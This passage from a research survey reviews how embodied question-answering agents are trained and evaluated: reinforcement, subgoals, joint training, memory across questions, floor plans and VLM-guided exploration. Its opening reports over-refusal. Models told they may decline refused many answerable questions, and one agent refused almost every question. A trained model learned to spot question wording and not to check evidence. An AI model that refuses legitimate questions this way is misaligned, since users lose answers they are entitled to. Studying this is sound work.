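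Telling a model that it may decline mostly made it decline more questions of both kinds, answerable and unanswerable. With a short instruction, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 75.9% of the unanswerable questions, up from 28.6%, but the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 76.9% to 56.8%. Its overall accuracy at deciding whether to answer stayed near 60%. One exploring agent with more detailed instructions declined 99.5% of the unanswerable questions, but only half of its refusals were justified. Since half of the questions were unanswerable, it was refusing almost every question.

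Training raised the model's accuracy at this decision from 59.6% to 86.5%, but the model had learned to recognize the wording of unanswerable questions, not to check whether it had seen enough. Accuracy was still 85.9% when Wu, Zhou and colleagues randomized the images, and 86.5% when they trained the model on text alone. A simple classifier based on word frequencies also reached 85.9%, because words such as "who" indicated that a question was unanswerable. Anand and colleagues found the same flaw in EQA v1. Pairing each question with two scenes, one where it can be answered and one where it can't, would remove the flaw here too.

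Such pairs would also test a case that AbstainEQA mostly leaves out, where the agent can't answer yet but could if it kept searching. More searching won't settle whether a painting is beautiful, but it could turn up a car the agent hasn't found yet. The agent therefore has to distinguish a house with no car from one where it hasn't looked in the garage.

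## Training experiments: reinforcement, subgoals, joint training and more houses

Cloned navigators get no practice at searching a house or recovering from a wrong turn, so researchers have tried other ways to train them. They have rewarded agents for their results, split long routes into subgoals, trained the answerer on the navigator's own frames, and given more weight to the steps where the expert changes action. These methods usually brought agents somewhat closer to the object in unseen houses. Their effect on answers was less predictable, and in some experiments answers improved even though navigation barely did.

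### Reinforcement with and without subgoals

PACMAN's reinforcement stage gave the agent 5 points for stopping and then answering correctly, and very little for approaching the object. On the enlarged EQA v1, this training barely changed navigation. Das and colleagues report that distance progress rose by 14 centimeters for starts at T-10 and 3 centimeters at T-30, and fell by 1 centimeter at T-50. Accuracy rose by between 0.9 and 1.7 points, which could easily be chance with about 900 test questions.

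They designed their next agent, NMC (Neural Modular Control), to make the rewards easier to learn from. Its upper-level network, the master policy, takes the question, the current image and its own previous choice as input and picks one of 64 subgoals. Fifty are to find a type of object, twelve to find a type of room, and the other two are to leave the current room and to answer. A lower-level network, or sub-policy, then chooses individual movements until it stops or runs out of steps, and control returns to the master policy. On the route from the bedroom to the fireplace, the master policy needs to make four correct choices ("exit room", "find living room", "find fireplace" and "answer"), while an agent that picks every turn and step directly needs to make dozens.

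A single sub-policy handles all 50 types of object, taking the object's name as an extra input, so practice at finding chairs can help it find pianos. Another sub-policy does the same for rooms.

A program creates demonstrations for both levels by cutting each expert route wherever it crosses into another room. It labels a piece "exit room" only when the agent has no choice of door, because the room has only one door, or has two and the agent entered through one of them. Otherwise, the label names a room to find. The demonstrations still contain no searching, because the expert routes are the shortest ones.

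Das and colleagues first used behavior cloning to train each network separately, training the master policy as if every subgoal would succeed. They then tuned the sub-policies with reinforcement learning. A sub-policy earned 1 point for stopping in the right kind of place, such as within 0.75 meters of the object, plus a reward for getting closer, and lost 0.02 points for each collision. To make early successes more likely, they started episodes at random points along the expert route. Whenever the success rate passed 40%, they dropped the 10% of remaining starting points nearest the goal. Finally, they tuned the master policy together with these imperfect sub-policies. It earned 1 point for a correct answer, plus a reward for any subgoal that brought the agent closer to the object.

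The four agents compared are PACMAN and NMC, each with and without reinforcement. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time, for starts at T-10, T-30 and T-50 in that order.

| Change | Effect on progress | Effect on accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding reinforcement to PACMAN | +0.14, +0.03, −0.01 m | +1.7, +1.7, +0.9 |
| Adding reinforcement to NMC | +0.38, +0.42, +0.49 m | +10.4, +4.3, +5.6 |
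| PACMAN to NMC, both only cloned | −0.25, +0.11, −0.31 m | −5.3, +1.4, −1.1 |
| PACMAN to NMC, both with reinforcement | −0.01, +0.50, +0.19 m | +3.4, +4.0, +3.6 |

Neither subgoals nor reinforcement helped much alone. Without reinforcement, NMC, the agent with subgoals, did worse than PACMAN from T-10 and T-50, and reinforcement without subgoals barely improved PACMAN. With both, progress from T-50 rose from PACMAN's 1.51 meters to 1.70, and accuracy rose from 40.8% to 44.3%. Das and colleagues credit the subgoals, which let the agent try out different rooms instead of different individual steps. This is plausible, but NMC also had a different reinforcement algorithm, new rewards and a penalty for collisions. They don't report training PACMAN the same way, which would have shown how much the subgoals contributed.

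It is odd that NMC's accuracy at T-10 was 3.4 points higher than PACMAN's, since both made the same progress and used the same answerer design. Some of that gap may be chance. NMC may also have ended up facing the object more often, which the distance measure doesn't capture.

From T-50, NMC still covered only 18% of the way. Its sub-policies had improved much more than this suggests. In 68 new houses, reinforcement nearly doubled the cloned version's success rate on some subgoals. However, each sub-policy in that test started in a suitable room, so a search for a sofa began in a room with a sofa, while the complete agent had to get to that room first. Das and colleagues also compared the master policy's subgoals with the expert's in new houses and found an overlap of only about 48%, even when they assumed that every subgoal would succeed. A different sequence can still lead to the object,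 so the overlap understates how well the master policy chose, but choosing where to go next was probably a large part of the remaining problem.

### Training the answerer on the navigator's own frames

Wu and colleagues used no reinforcement. Their navigator is a two-layer LSTM that predicts the expert's next action, with no subgoals or controller. The answerer has the same design as PACMAN's. It first trains on frames from the expert route, and as the navigator becomes more accurate, the training gradually adds frames from the navigator's predicted routes. This gives the answerer some practice with the views it will have in a test house. Das and colleagues had avoided this for PACMAN because they feared the answerer would learn to guess.

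From T-50, before any adaptation to the test house, Wu and colleagues' agent moved 2.36 meters closer to the object and answered 47.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 1.70 meters and 44.3% for NMC. Its lead in navigation is smaller when measured as a share of the starting distance, 21% compared with 18%, because NMC started closer to the object.

Wu and colleagues ran no version with separate training, so the effect of joint training can't be separated from that of the simpler navigator. Joint training changes the frames that the answerer receives, but choosing a frame means choosing an action, which is a discrete step. The ordinary gradient descent they used can't pass an error in the answer back through that step to correct the navigator. The better progress therefore probably came from the plain LSTM or from some detail of the implementation.

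NMC was slightly more accurate than the jointly trained agent from T-10, with 53.6% against 52.9%, but its accuracy fell by 9.3 points between T-10 and T-50, while the jointly trained agent's fell by 5.6. We would expect this if practice with bad frames raised g, the accuracy without a useful view, and left the accuracy with a good view about the same.

If so, the agent mostly got better at ignoring irrelevant images. Its 47.3% from T-50 is close to the 46.1% that PACMAN's question encoder scores without images, and below the 50.3% of the best blind model. The answerer may have learned to guess, as was feared, which would still raise the score on a test where guessing works this well.

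### Giving more weight to changes of action

In MP3D-EQA, the set of scanned homes, Wijmans and colleagues changed neither the navigator nor its demonstrations. They changed how much each step of the expert route counts. This was their remedy for networks that simply copy the previous action. They call it inflection weighting, where an inflection is a step at which the expert's action differs from the one before. If the training routes contain N steps and n of them are inflections, the weight of step t is

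w(t) = N/n if a(t) ≠ a(t−1), and 1 otherwise

and the quantity to minimize is the weighted average of the prediction errors ℓ(t):

L = Σ w(t)·ℓ(t) / Σ w(t)

In their data, the ratio of steps to inflections, N/n, is about 5.7. On a 57-step route with 10 inflections, ordinary training gives the inflections 10 of the 57 units of weight, or 18%. The new weighting gives them 57 units and leaves the other 47 steps at one unit each, which raises the inflections' share to 55%.

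Wijmans and colleagues trained all their navigators both ways. The table shows networks with memory, starting from T-50, before and after the change.

| Inputs besides the previous action | Progress | View quality | Actions ending in a collision | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 → 1.71 m | 0.03 → 0.08 | 63% → 23% | 35.6% → 36.3% |
| Camera | 1.04 → 1.37 m | 0.03 → 0.08 | 59% → 26% | 35.3% → 38.4% |
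| Camera and question | 0.97 → 1.35 m | 0.03 → 0.08 | 59% → 26% | 35.6% → 38.4% |
| 3D points | 1.30 → 1.73 m | 0.09 → 0.08 | 39% → 18% | 37.6% → 39.0% |
| Camera and 3D points | 1.11 → 1.76 m | 0.04 → 0.11 | 52% → 19% | 35.3% → 36.3% |

The blind network's results are the best evidence that copying was a real problem. With ordinary training, its scores from T-10 and T-30 exactly match those of the navigator that only walks forward. Although it had a memory, it had learned only to keep going. With the new weights, it learned to turn and stop.

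Wijmans and colleagues slightly understate their results when they write that the better navigation did not lead to better answers. The two navigators that used a camera without 3D points gained about 3 points each from T-50, and the average gain over all eight networks with memory was 1.3 points. Answer accuracy with correct routes was 45.1%, so even the 3-point gains closed only about a third of the gap. It is also hard to know how reliable these gains are, because the published margins of about 1.4 points are too narrow for a single run through 239 questions and must come from many episodes that reuse the same questions and homes.

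Researchers usually choose which saved version of a network to test by its prediction error on held-out expert routes. Wijmans and colleagues found that the weighted error predicted how well the agent would perform on its own much better than the ordinary error did. This finding may be more useful than the gain itself, because relying on the ordinary error may lead researchers to discard the better navigator.

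### More houses

All of these methods try to get more out of a fixed set of buildings. Wijmans and colleagues, for instance, generated about 11,800 expert routes in 57 homes, or about 200 per home, by starting each training question from about 15 different places. These extra routes give a network more practice at turning and stopping, but also more chances to memorize which door leads to the kitchen in each home.

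Training on more houses should help with that, because the accidental color patterns that the House3D team blamed are much less likely to hold across several hundred houses than across 20. The network then has to rely on cues that hold in more houses, such as tiles or the edge of a counter seen through a doorway.

Adding houses would make memorization harder and improve the agent's guesses about typical layouts, but it would not teach an agent trained by behavior cloning to search, because the expert routes it copies never include searching.

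None of the EQA v1 and MP3D-EQA experiments described here trained the same agent on different numbers of houses, say 50, 200 and 600, and tested each version in the same new buildings. Comparing results across the two datasets doesn't isolate the effect of adding houses. NMC trained on 648 houses and covered 18% of the way to the object from T-50, while the camera navigator of Wijmans and colleagues trained on 57 and covered 39%. This doesn't show that fewer houses are better, because NMC started almost three times as far from the object.

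### Learning two tasks at once

A second task in the same place can also make a network's training more varied. In *Embodied Multimodal Multitask Learning*, Chaplot, Lee and colleagues trained one network both to answer questions and to follow instructions such as "Go to the red torch". Most of their 2019 experiments used a single room with five objects in the video game Doom.

The experiment tested whether the network could transfer knowledge of a word between following instructions and answering questions. The words "blue" and "torch" appeared in some training instructions but in no training questions, while "red" and "pillar" appeared in some training questions but in no training instructions. The test used only questions and instructions containing the words missing from that task's training. To answer "What color is the torch?", the network had to use what it had learned about torches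 by walking to them.

The network makes this possible by producing one coarse grid over the image for each word in its vocabulary. The grid for "torch" should have high values wherever there is a torch. To answer the question about the torch's color, the network uses this grid to select a region of the image, then checks which color grids have high values there. Both tasks use the same grids, so improvements from training on one can help the other.

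In the easier version of the room, where all the objects are in view from the start, training the same network on both tasks rather than one raised accuracy on the test questions from 31% to 53%, and success on the test instructions from 63% to 86%. When Chaplot and colleagues also gave the network labels showing where objects and colors appeared in the image, adding the second task raised accuracy on the questions from 34% to 58%. Other designs benefited far less from the second task. Several got nearly everything right in training, but all of them did worse on the test questions than a network that read only the text, which scored 33%. A network that combined question and image the way PACMAN does scored 12%.

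In a House3D house, the advantage was much smaller. The network answered 89% of the training questions correctly but only 29% of the test questions, compared with 23% for text alone. Training and testing used the same house, with new object colors in each episode, and there were only two test questions. The experiment shows that learning two tasks can help with unfamiliar words, but whether it helps in an unfamiliar building is still unknown.

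### Training large models to explore

By 2026, the network was often a vision-language model with billions of parameters that could already recognize objects such as a torch. If such a model scores higher than PACMAN, that is weak evidence that its training method is better. A useful comparison starts from the same model and changes only the training.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make one such comparison in *Explore with Long-term Memory*. Their agent has to find several objects in a scanned home, one after another, and then answer questions about what it saw. It is trained on 145 homes and tested on 36 others. The agent uses frontier exploration, with the model choosing where to go next, and it can search its stored images with a short written query.

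Wang and colleagues compared two agents built on the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the same searchable memory. RA-Mem had no extra training, while MemoryExplorer was trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO, an algorithm that generates several responses to the same input (here, five) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A response earned 0.2 points for the correct next action, 0.2 for the correct boundary, 0.4 for a correct answer and 0.2 for proper formatting. Wang and colleagues reduced the reward if the action and the boundary contradicted each other, and raised it if the model made a working query to its memory.

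| Result in unseen homes | RA-Mem | MemoryExplorer |
|---|---|---|
| Success (stopping within 1 m), 828 goals | 20.5% | 22.1% |
| SPL | 11.4% | 14.3% |
| Free-text answers, score out of 100 | 34.7 | 39.0 |
| Multiple-choice answers | 55.2% | 64.8% |

The training improved the agent's answers much more than its search. Multiple-choice accuracy rose by almost 10 points, while the agent found only about 13 more of the 828 objects, which could be due to chance. Its routes did become more direct. The average efficiency of successful searches, calculated by dividing SPL by the success rate, rose from 56% to 65%. The pattern was similar on GOAT-Bench, another test of finding several objects in turn, where success rose from 42.8% to 46.4% and SPL from 22.0% to 28.0%.

 

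Wang and colleagues trained the model on moments sampled from routes planned by the simulator, and the action reward depends on matching the planned action. Although the method is reinforcement learning, the model therefore gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, as in behavior cloning.

A smaller test, with 272 goals, supports this reading. The agent found 57 of the objects before training, 56 after training on navigation alone, and 64 after training that also covered memory queries and questions. Wang and colleagues conclude that learning to search the memory is what matters. The numbers are small, but they don't suggest that more practice at copying planned routes would have helped.

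*From Views to Worlds* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lets a model see the results of its own choices during training, though not in a building. The model receives a few photographs of a scene and a question about the layout, such as what would be on the left after turning around. Software builds a 3D reconstruction of the scene from the photographs. The model can then turn, move or zoom to get a new picture from the reconstruction, or ask in words which objects are visible and how two viewpoints relate. It has at most four rounds of this before it must answer.

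Training began with demonstrations from a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B. The larger model explored the reconstruction step by step, with the same kind of information the smaller model would have, so its demonstrations include searching, unlike the expert routes in EQA v1. Tian and colleagues discarded the attempts that ended in a wrong answer.

Reinforcement followed, again with GRPO. The reward for a whole attempt is

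R = r(format) + r(answer) + r(explore) + λ·r(match) − β·p(action)

The first three terms reward a valid format, a correct answer and at least some valid exploration. The last two directly address the credit assignment problem by scoring individual steps. The term r(match) rewards actions that match those the large model preferred, and p(action) penalizes failed commands and useless ones, such as moving to a viewpoint where the picture is empty. The coefficients λ and β weight these two terms.

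The next table shows accuracy on 1,050 questions. Every row uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so model size plays no part in the differences.

| Training | Photographs only | With exploration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 43.8% |
| Demonstrations | 65.2% | 71.3% |
| Reinforcement | 69.5% | 83.9% |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement | 74.8% | 90.8% |

Training on the benchmark's own practice questions more than doubled accuracy even when the model saw only the photographs, so much of the improvement has nothing to do with exploring. The gap between the two columns is a better measure of exploration, and it grew from 9 points without training to 16 with both stages. After demonstrations alone the gap was only 6 points, and on questions about rotating viewpoints, exploring lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 43.0%. Copying a good explorer was evidently not enough, and reinforcement reversed these losses.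 Leaving out the step-by-step rewards reduced the final score only from 90.8% to 89.0%.

Training also made up for a large difference in model size. The 235-billion-parameter teacher, using the same exploration tools but with no training on the task, scored 59.6%, 31 points below its 7-billion-parameter student. It is unclear whether a student trained this way would find a car in an unseen house, because this one never has to walk through a door or avoid a table.

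Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *ScoutVLA*, a study with drones, that training one network to move and to answer can create a new problem. Their task covers only the last part of EQA, when the target is already in view but the drone must find an angle from which it can answer. For example, it may have to fly behind a truck to read its license plate. The test targets were new to the agent, which is less demanding than a new environment.

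ScoutVLA combines a vision-language model with a second network that produces smooth flight movements. Lu and colleagues trained it on more than 40,000 simulated flights, and knocked the drone off course in 30% of them to teach it to recover. The model first learned to fly, then alternated between training on flying and training on answering questions. During this second stage, a barrier kept errors in flying from altering the parts of the model that handle language.

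With that barrier, the complete ScoutVLA system ended with the target in view in 81.0% of the tests and answered 72.7% of the questions correctly. Without it, those figures fell to 52.1% and 10.3%, so the two kinds of training damaged each other. Removing LoRA, a small set of extra trainable weights, barely changed how often the system ended with the target in view (80.9%) but cut correct answers to 12.3%. These comparisons are between versions of the same model. ScoutVLA's lead over rival systems was much larger, with the best rival answering 17.0% of the questions correctly, but that comparison does not separate the effect of ScoutVLA's design from the effect of its training on this task.

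Lu and colleagues also measured how much of the accuracy came from better views and how much from a trained answerer. They gave the drone's final images to Qwen3-VL, a general model with no training on the task. It answered 45.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.7% from the starting images. ScoutVLA's own answerer scored 72.7%. Better views therefore added about 36 percentage points, and the trained answerer added about 27 more.

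## Letting the agent learn or remember the house it is tested in

The training methods discussed so far change an agent before it enters the test house. Researchers have also made that house more familiar to the agent, by training it on routes through the house, letting it keep what it saw during earlier questions, or giving it a floor plan. Such help tests whether agents fail because they don't know their way around. If that is the cause, knowing the house should bring them closer to the object they are asked about and improve their answers. A better score doesn't show that the agent generalizes to new houses, because the house is no longer new to it.

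### Calibration with markers

In 2019, Wu and colleagues tried getting an agent used to the EQA v1 test houses. In each of the 58 houses, they put five objects that don't appear in EQA v1 at random places: a mailbox, a safe, shoes, a tripod and a cloth. A program then wrote a question about the color of each one, 290 questions in all. They call the procedure calibration because it resembles calibrating a new camera. A user who has just put a red mailbox in the hall already knows its color and asks about it only to get the agent used to the house.

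They argue that this needs no extra supervision, since the user knows the answers. However, the training did not use the answers. For each marker, the A* algorithm computed the shortest path to it from a random starting point, and the navigator learned to copy that path, as it had in the training houses.

Training on so few routes could make the network forget what it had learned from hundreds of other houses. Wu and colleagues therefore kept a frozen copy of the original navigator, gave both copies the same inputs, and penalized the new one for drifting away from the old. If hᵢ is the new network's hidden state (its internal memory) at step i, and hᵢ′ is the old network's, the penalty is

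L(old) = Σ [1 − cos(hᵢ, hᵢ′)]

which is zero when the two states always point in the same direction. The full loss is

L = λ·L(old) + (1 − λ)·L(route)

where L(route) is the error in predicting the actions on the marker routes. With λ at 0 the network learns only the new routes, and with λ at 1 it only tries to stay as it was. Navigation was best at λ = 0.2.

The table gives the results for starts at T-10, T-30 and T-50, in that order.

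| Navigator | Progress | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Not adapted | 0.23, 1.48, 2.36 m | 52.9%, 48.0%, 47.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on marker routes | 0.13, 1.52, 3.27 m | 52.1%, 48.2%, 48.3% |
| Marker routes plus the penalty | 0.19, 1.53, 3.39 m | 52.2%, 48.9%, 48.8% |

From T-50, calibration added 1.03 meters of progress, but ordinary fine-tuning alone achieved 0.91 meters of that. The agent still stopped about 7.6 meters from the object. Wu and colleagues report notable gains from both T-30 and T-50, but the gain from T-30 was only 5 centimeters. They found no gain from T-10 and attribute this to the object often being in view already, which doesn't explain why the gain from T-30 was so small.

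Accuracy from T-50 rose by only 1.5 points, about 14 of the 933 questions, which could be chance. It stayed below the best blind model's 50.3%. The agent was probably still in the wrong room in many episodes, and its answerer, which shares PACMAN's design, might not have benefited much from a good view.

One objection is that the routes are privileged information, since A* needs the map that the task denies the agent. Wu and colleagues reply that a user could mark the shortest paths where A* isn't available. Guiding a home robot to five objects would take its owner little effort, but each marked route gives the agent part of the house's layout. A fair comparison would be with an agent that builds a map from the same five guided walks, but Wu and colleagues exclude map building as beyond the scope of the task.

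The experiment also didn't include an agent adapted on markers in another house, which would have shown how much of the gain came from knowing the test house. Extra practice probably explains little of the gain, since the agent had already trained on 7,190 questions.

Researchers still adapt navigators to the test building, though they now work mostly on navigators that follow written directions. According to *Asking Less, Adapting Better* (2026), many adaptation methods update the model at every step using a signal that needs no labels, such as the model's confidence. Newer methods ask a person for feedback, and their success depends on which routes and steps the person judges. *NavTTT* (2026) deals with forgetting by updating a small memory network and leaving the main model fixed, which is simpler than Wu and colleagues' approach.

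In *MemVLN* (2026), a robot trained on 24 demonstrations in one real place and then attempted six other routes there. This training raised its success rate from 40% to 47%. If the robot made 30 attempts, which would fit those percentages, the gain is two more successes. A better memory for the current route had already raised the rate from 17% to 40% without any training in that place.

### Many questions in one building

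An agent can also get to know a building while answering questions about it, without any guided routes. Cai, Janga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Episodic Evaluation*, grouped OpenEQA questions by building and had four existing agents answer each group in a fixed random order. Most buildings had between 10 and 13 questions. Each agent did this once with its memory cleared before every question and once with its memory kept. Everything else, including the network weights, stayed the same. When the memory is kept, only the first question in each building tests the agent in an unfamiliar place.

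| Agent | What it keeps | Accuracy, cleared → kept | Path length, cleared → kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreEQA | A map of free floor, with scores for frontiers | 43.8% → 46.5% | 84.3 → 84.3 m |
| MemoryEQA | Images with their positions and descriptions | 61.0% → 62.4% | 43.6 → 43.9 m |
| 3D-Mem | Images linked to the positions of objects | 25.5% → 58.8% | 5.6 → 2.6 m |
| Uni-NaVid | The network's own internal state | 36.4% → 37.3% | 12.2 → 12.4 m |

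Only 3D-Mem gained much. The paper's text says that memory also shortened the routes of weaker designs, but these figures show no such saving.

ExploreEQA keeps an occupancy map, a grid that marks each patch of floor as free, blocked or unknown. Suppose the agent crosses the kitchen while looking for the bathroom, and the next question is about the color of the mug on the kitchen counter. The map records that the agent has been in the kitchen, but not the mug or its color. It could also steer the agent away from the kitchen, because a fully mapped room has no frontier left to explore.

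Uni-NaVid chooses its movements from a short run of recent frames, and every episode in its training began with an empty history. A history full of frames from earlier questions is therefore a distribution shift. Cai, Janga and colleagues warn that this can lower accuracy, though here accuracy rose by about a point.

Remembering earlier routes through a home can make an agent worse at following new ones. In *Iterative Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Krantz, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) had agents follow up to 100 sets of written directions in a row in the same home. One agent took its past images and actions as input. When the researchers extended that history to include earlier routes, the agent's success rate in unseen homes fell from 56% to 38%. After retraining for the longer history, its best success rate was 39%.

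Agents that built a map with labeled objects benefited from keeping it from one set of directions to the next, but only if they had trained that way. Their success rose from 31% to 35%, while success fell from 33% to 29% for agents that had trained with a fresh map each time. Krantz and colleagues conclude that an agent has to learn how to use a map of earlier visits.

In another test, the agent trained with lasting maps had a complete map of the home from the start. It succeeded on 34% of routes, no better than with a map it had built up along the way. For these agents, an unknown layout was a small part of the problem. After each attempt, the simulator also walked the agent to the correct goal and on to the next starting point, which helped it build its lasting map.

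### What stored images add

*3D-Mem* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) stores the agent's memory as ordinary images. The agent detects objects, estimates where they are, and groups those that appear together in a single image. It keeps one image for each group, so every detected object is in at least one stored picture. For a new question, a vision-language model picks the relevant types of object from a list, and the agent retrieves only the images that contain them. A picture taken on the way to the bathroom can therefore help answer a later question about the color of a mug.

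Cai, Janga and colleagues asked 3D-Mem three questions in one home. When they cleared its memory between questions, it got one right, and it answered a question about the color of a smoke detector with something about a coat closet. It got all three right when it kept its memory, because it had already photographed the smoke detector while working on the first question.

Cai, Janga and colleagues conclude that an agent needs spatially grounded memory to become more accurate and more efficient. The 33-point gain looks less decisive because MemoryEQA scored 61.0% with its memory cleared, which is more than 3D-Mem scored with its memory kept. MemoryEQA also stores a position with each image, so the two designs differ less than the conclusion suggests.

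3D-Mem and MemoryEQA differ far more in how much they explore. The path lengths appear to be averages per question, so 3D-Mem, starting with an empty memory, walked under 6 meters before answering, and MemoryEQA walked 44. An agent that stops exploring that early has a lot to gain from keeping what it saw on previous walks. Over ten questions at 2.6 meters each, 3D-Mem would walk 26 meters, less than MemoryEQA walks for one. That is much less walking, but to compare the memory designs alone, a test would have to let both agents explore equally far.

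The same four agents also ran on a four-legged robot in a lab, a lobby and a hallway, with five questions in each place. Uni-NaVid also ran on a rooftop terrace. When the agents kept their memory, 3D-Mem's accuracy rose from 20% to 40% and MemoryEQA's from 40% to 47%, while ExploreEQA's fell from 33% to 26% and Uni-NaVid's stayed at 15%. With about 15 questions per condition, 3D-Mem's gain is three questions, and the changes for MemoryEQA and ExploreEQA are one question each.

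### Remembering the search or remembering the house

Memory can help an agent keep track of its current search, which is useful even in a house it has never entered, and retain what it learned on earlier visits. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured these two uses separately in *VTM-Nav*. Their agent looks for a type of object, such as a plant, and starts each search at a new random point. It builds a graph of the rooms that records the objects it has seen in each.

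Over 2,000 searches in 20 homes, Xu and colleagues' agent succeeded 59.6% of the time when it kept its memory between searches and 59.4% when they cleared its memory after each one. The agent they had built it from, which starts each search with no knowledge of the home, succeeded 55.0% of the time. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from better searching, which would carry over to a new house. Remembering the house added 0.2 points to the success rate and made the routes somewhat more direct, raising SPL from 30.5% to 31.8%.

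This benefit is surprisingly small after an average of 100 searches per home. One difficulty is that the agent has to work out which remembered room it is in before it can use its memory of the house. On another set of 1,000 searches, success rose by 2.7 points from the first half of the searches in each home to the second, compared with 0.7 points for the original agent. Xu and colleagues caution that the later searches may simply have been easier.

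A record of earlier exploration could also help an agent decide when to stop looking. Cai, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Vision to Geometry*, built an agent that tracks how much of each room its camera has covered:

coverage = (floor area of the room seen so far) / (total floor area of the room)

The agent may answer only if its coverage of every room relevant to the question is above a threshold. Otherwise it keeps exploring. If it has no answer and nowhere left to look, it reports that the question can't be answered. This lets it distinguish between a garage with no car in it and a garage it hasn't searched.

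The test covered 60 scanned homes, with three answerable and two unanswerable questions in each, asked in random order. The last column counts a home only if the agent got all five right.

| Agent | Score per question | All five right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without images | 26.6% | 1.8% |
| 3D-Mem | 31.2% | 1.2% |
| New agent, without coverage | 39.1% | 5.8% |
| New agent, with coverage | 48.8% | 14.5% |

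The version without coverage kept its other memories but lost almost 10 points per question. It also lacked a rule that sends the agent toward large unseen areas, so the loss isn't all due to stopping too early. Cai, Kong and colleagues tested the two parts separately on a related task, finding objects that may not exist. Success fell from 68.0% to 56.3% without the coverage check and to 53.7% without the exploration rule.

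### Giving the agent a floor plan

Gassol Puigjaner and Alexis (2026), in *Hierarchical Floorplan-Guided Vision-Language Exploration for Embodied Question Answering*, gave their agent, HFLEX-EQA, a floor plan before it started exploring. In simulation, a program builds the plan from the room labels that come with the scanned homes. For a real robot, they made it by hand from the known layout. They call the plan "estimated", although the agent doesn't work it out from its camera. The plan lists the rooms and which ones adjoin, but doesn't include distances or the agent's location.

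Suppose the agent is in a kitchen and the question is about a bed. A vision-language model chooses "bedroom" as the type of room to find. The agent then looks up every kitchen on the plan, since it can't tell which one it is in, and lists the types of room next to them. Each type c gets a weight based on d(c), the smallest number of room changes between it and a bedroom:

w(c) = exp(−d(c)) / Σ exp(−d(c′))

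where the sum runs over all the types on the list. If the kitchen adjoins a hall that leads straight to a bedroom, d is 1 for the hall. If it also adjoins a dining room with no other exit, d is 3 for the dining room, because the way to the bedroom goes back through the kitchen. The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12.

The agent then compares the view at each frontier with these types of room, so a frontier that looks like a hall scores well. This match makes up 55% of the frontier's score. Another 35% depends on whether the view looks like an entrance to a bedroom, and 10% on the size of the frontier.

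The next table shows results with Gemini 3.5 Pro on multiple-choice questions, 108 from OpenEQA and 114 from the set published with ExploreEQA. GraphEQA, another exploring agent, received the plan only as extra text in its prompt.

| Agent | OpenEQA accuracy | OpenEQA path | ExploreEQA accuracy | ExploreEQA path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFLEX-EQA with plan | 75.0% | 13.0 m | 63.2% | 19.6 m |
| HFLEX-EQA without plan | 64.8% | 13.1 m | 53.5% | 18.2 m |
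| GraphEQA with plan | 43.5% | 6.1 m | 57.0% | 6.8 m |
| GraphEQA without plan | 46.3% | 4.7 m | 54.4% | 5.5 m |

The plan raised HFLEX-EQA's accuracy by about 10 points on both sets. Each gain is 11 more correct answers, roughly one and a half standard errors, so the agreement between the two sets is more convincing than either result alone. The routes didn't get shorter. The plan may have led the agent to more useful rooms for the same amount of walking, but it also limited which labels the model could give to rooms, which could have helped by itself. GraphEQA answered three fewer questions correctly on one set and three more on the other, so having the plan in the prompt was not enough to improve accuracy.

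Floor plans have also helped agents that only navigate. *FloVerse* (2026) reports that floor plans made agents more successful and efficient in unseen buildings, whether the goal was a point, an object or an image. In *FloorPlan-VLN* (2026), an agent given a floor plan and short directions had a success rate over 60% higher, in relative terms, than adapted versions of earlier agents, though differences in the agents' designs also affect that comparison.

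Most of HFLEX-EQA's remaining errors seem to have causes other than failing to recognize objects. When Gassol Puigjaner and Alexis gave it the simulator's true labels as well as the floor plan, its accuracy rose only from 75.0% to 79.6% on the OpenEQA questions and from 63.2% to 64.0% on the others. Its routes also became shorter, at 9.5 meters for the first set and 16.6 meters for the second.

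## Pretrained vision-language models that explore without training in houses

By 2024, researchers could build an EQA agent without training any part of it on houses. A VLM already recognizes most household objects and can guess which doorway leads to a kitchen, and ordinary mapping and path-planning software can steer the agent.

An agent that explores without training in houses has no familiar buildings, so we can't measure a gap between its performance in familiar and unfamiliar ones. It also has a depth camera and, in simulation, its exact position, which PACMAN lacked in test houses. This information makes it easy to find free floor, but the agent still has the harder task of deciding where to search, what to remember and when to stop.

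### From depth images to a destination

Ren, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Explore until Confident*, built the agent that later papers call ExploreEQA. At each step the robot stands still and takes a color image and a depth image. The software divides the space into small cubes, uses the depth image to mark each cube as free or occupied, and flattens the result into a floor map. A point on the map is free if every cube above it, up to the camera's height of 1.5 meters, is free. Only cubes fairly close to the robot count as explored, so the robot has a reason to approach corners it has seen only from a distance.

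Plain frontier exploration would pick the next frontier without regard to the question. Ren and colleagues instead use the VLM to mark parts of the map as promising. The software picks three well-separated points of free floor in the current image and prints the letters A, B and C on them. The prompt contains the question and asks which letter to explore, and the model's probability for each letter is that point's local value, L. A second prompt asks whether any direction in the image is worth exploring at all. The probability of "Yes" is the global value, G, which all three points share. The semantic value of a point p is

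SV(p) = exp(τ₁·L(p) + τ₂·G)

where τ₁ and τ₂ set how strongly the robot follows the model's advice.

Suppose the question is whether the stove is off, and the robot is in a hall with three exits. The model gives the exits local values of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and gives "Yes" 0.9. With both constants at 3, one of the settings that Ren and colleagues tried, the exits' semantic values are about 122, 27 and 20. Later the robot faces the inside of a closet, where "Yes" gets only 0.1. A direction there with a local value of 0.7 has a semantic value of about 11, which is lower than that of the worst exit from the hall. Without G, that direction would have the same semantic value as the best exit.

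The software smooths these values over the map and picks the next frontier at random, favoring those with high values at the frontier or within about 3 meters beyond it. A planner then moves the robot up to 3 meters along a collision-free path, and the cycle repeats.

### Calibrated stopping

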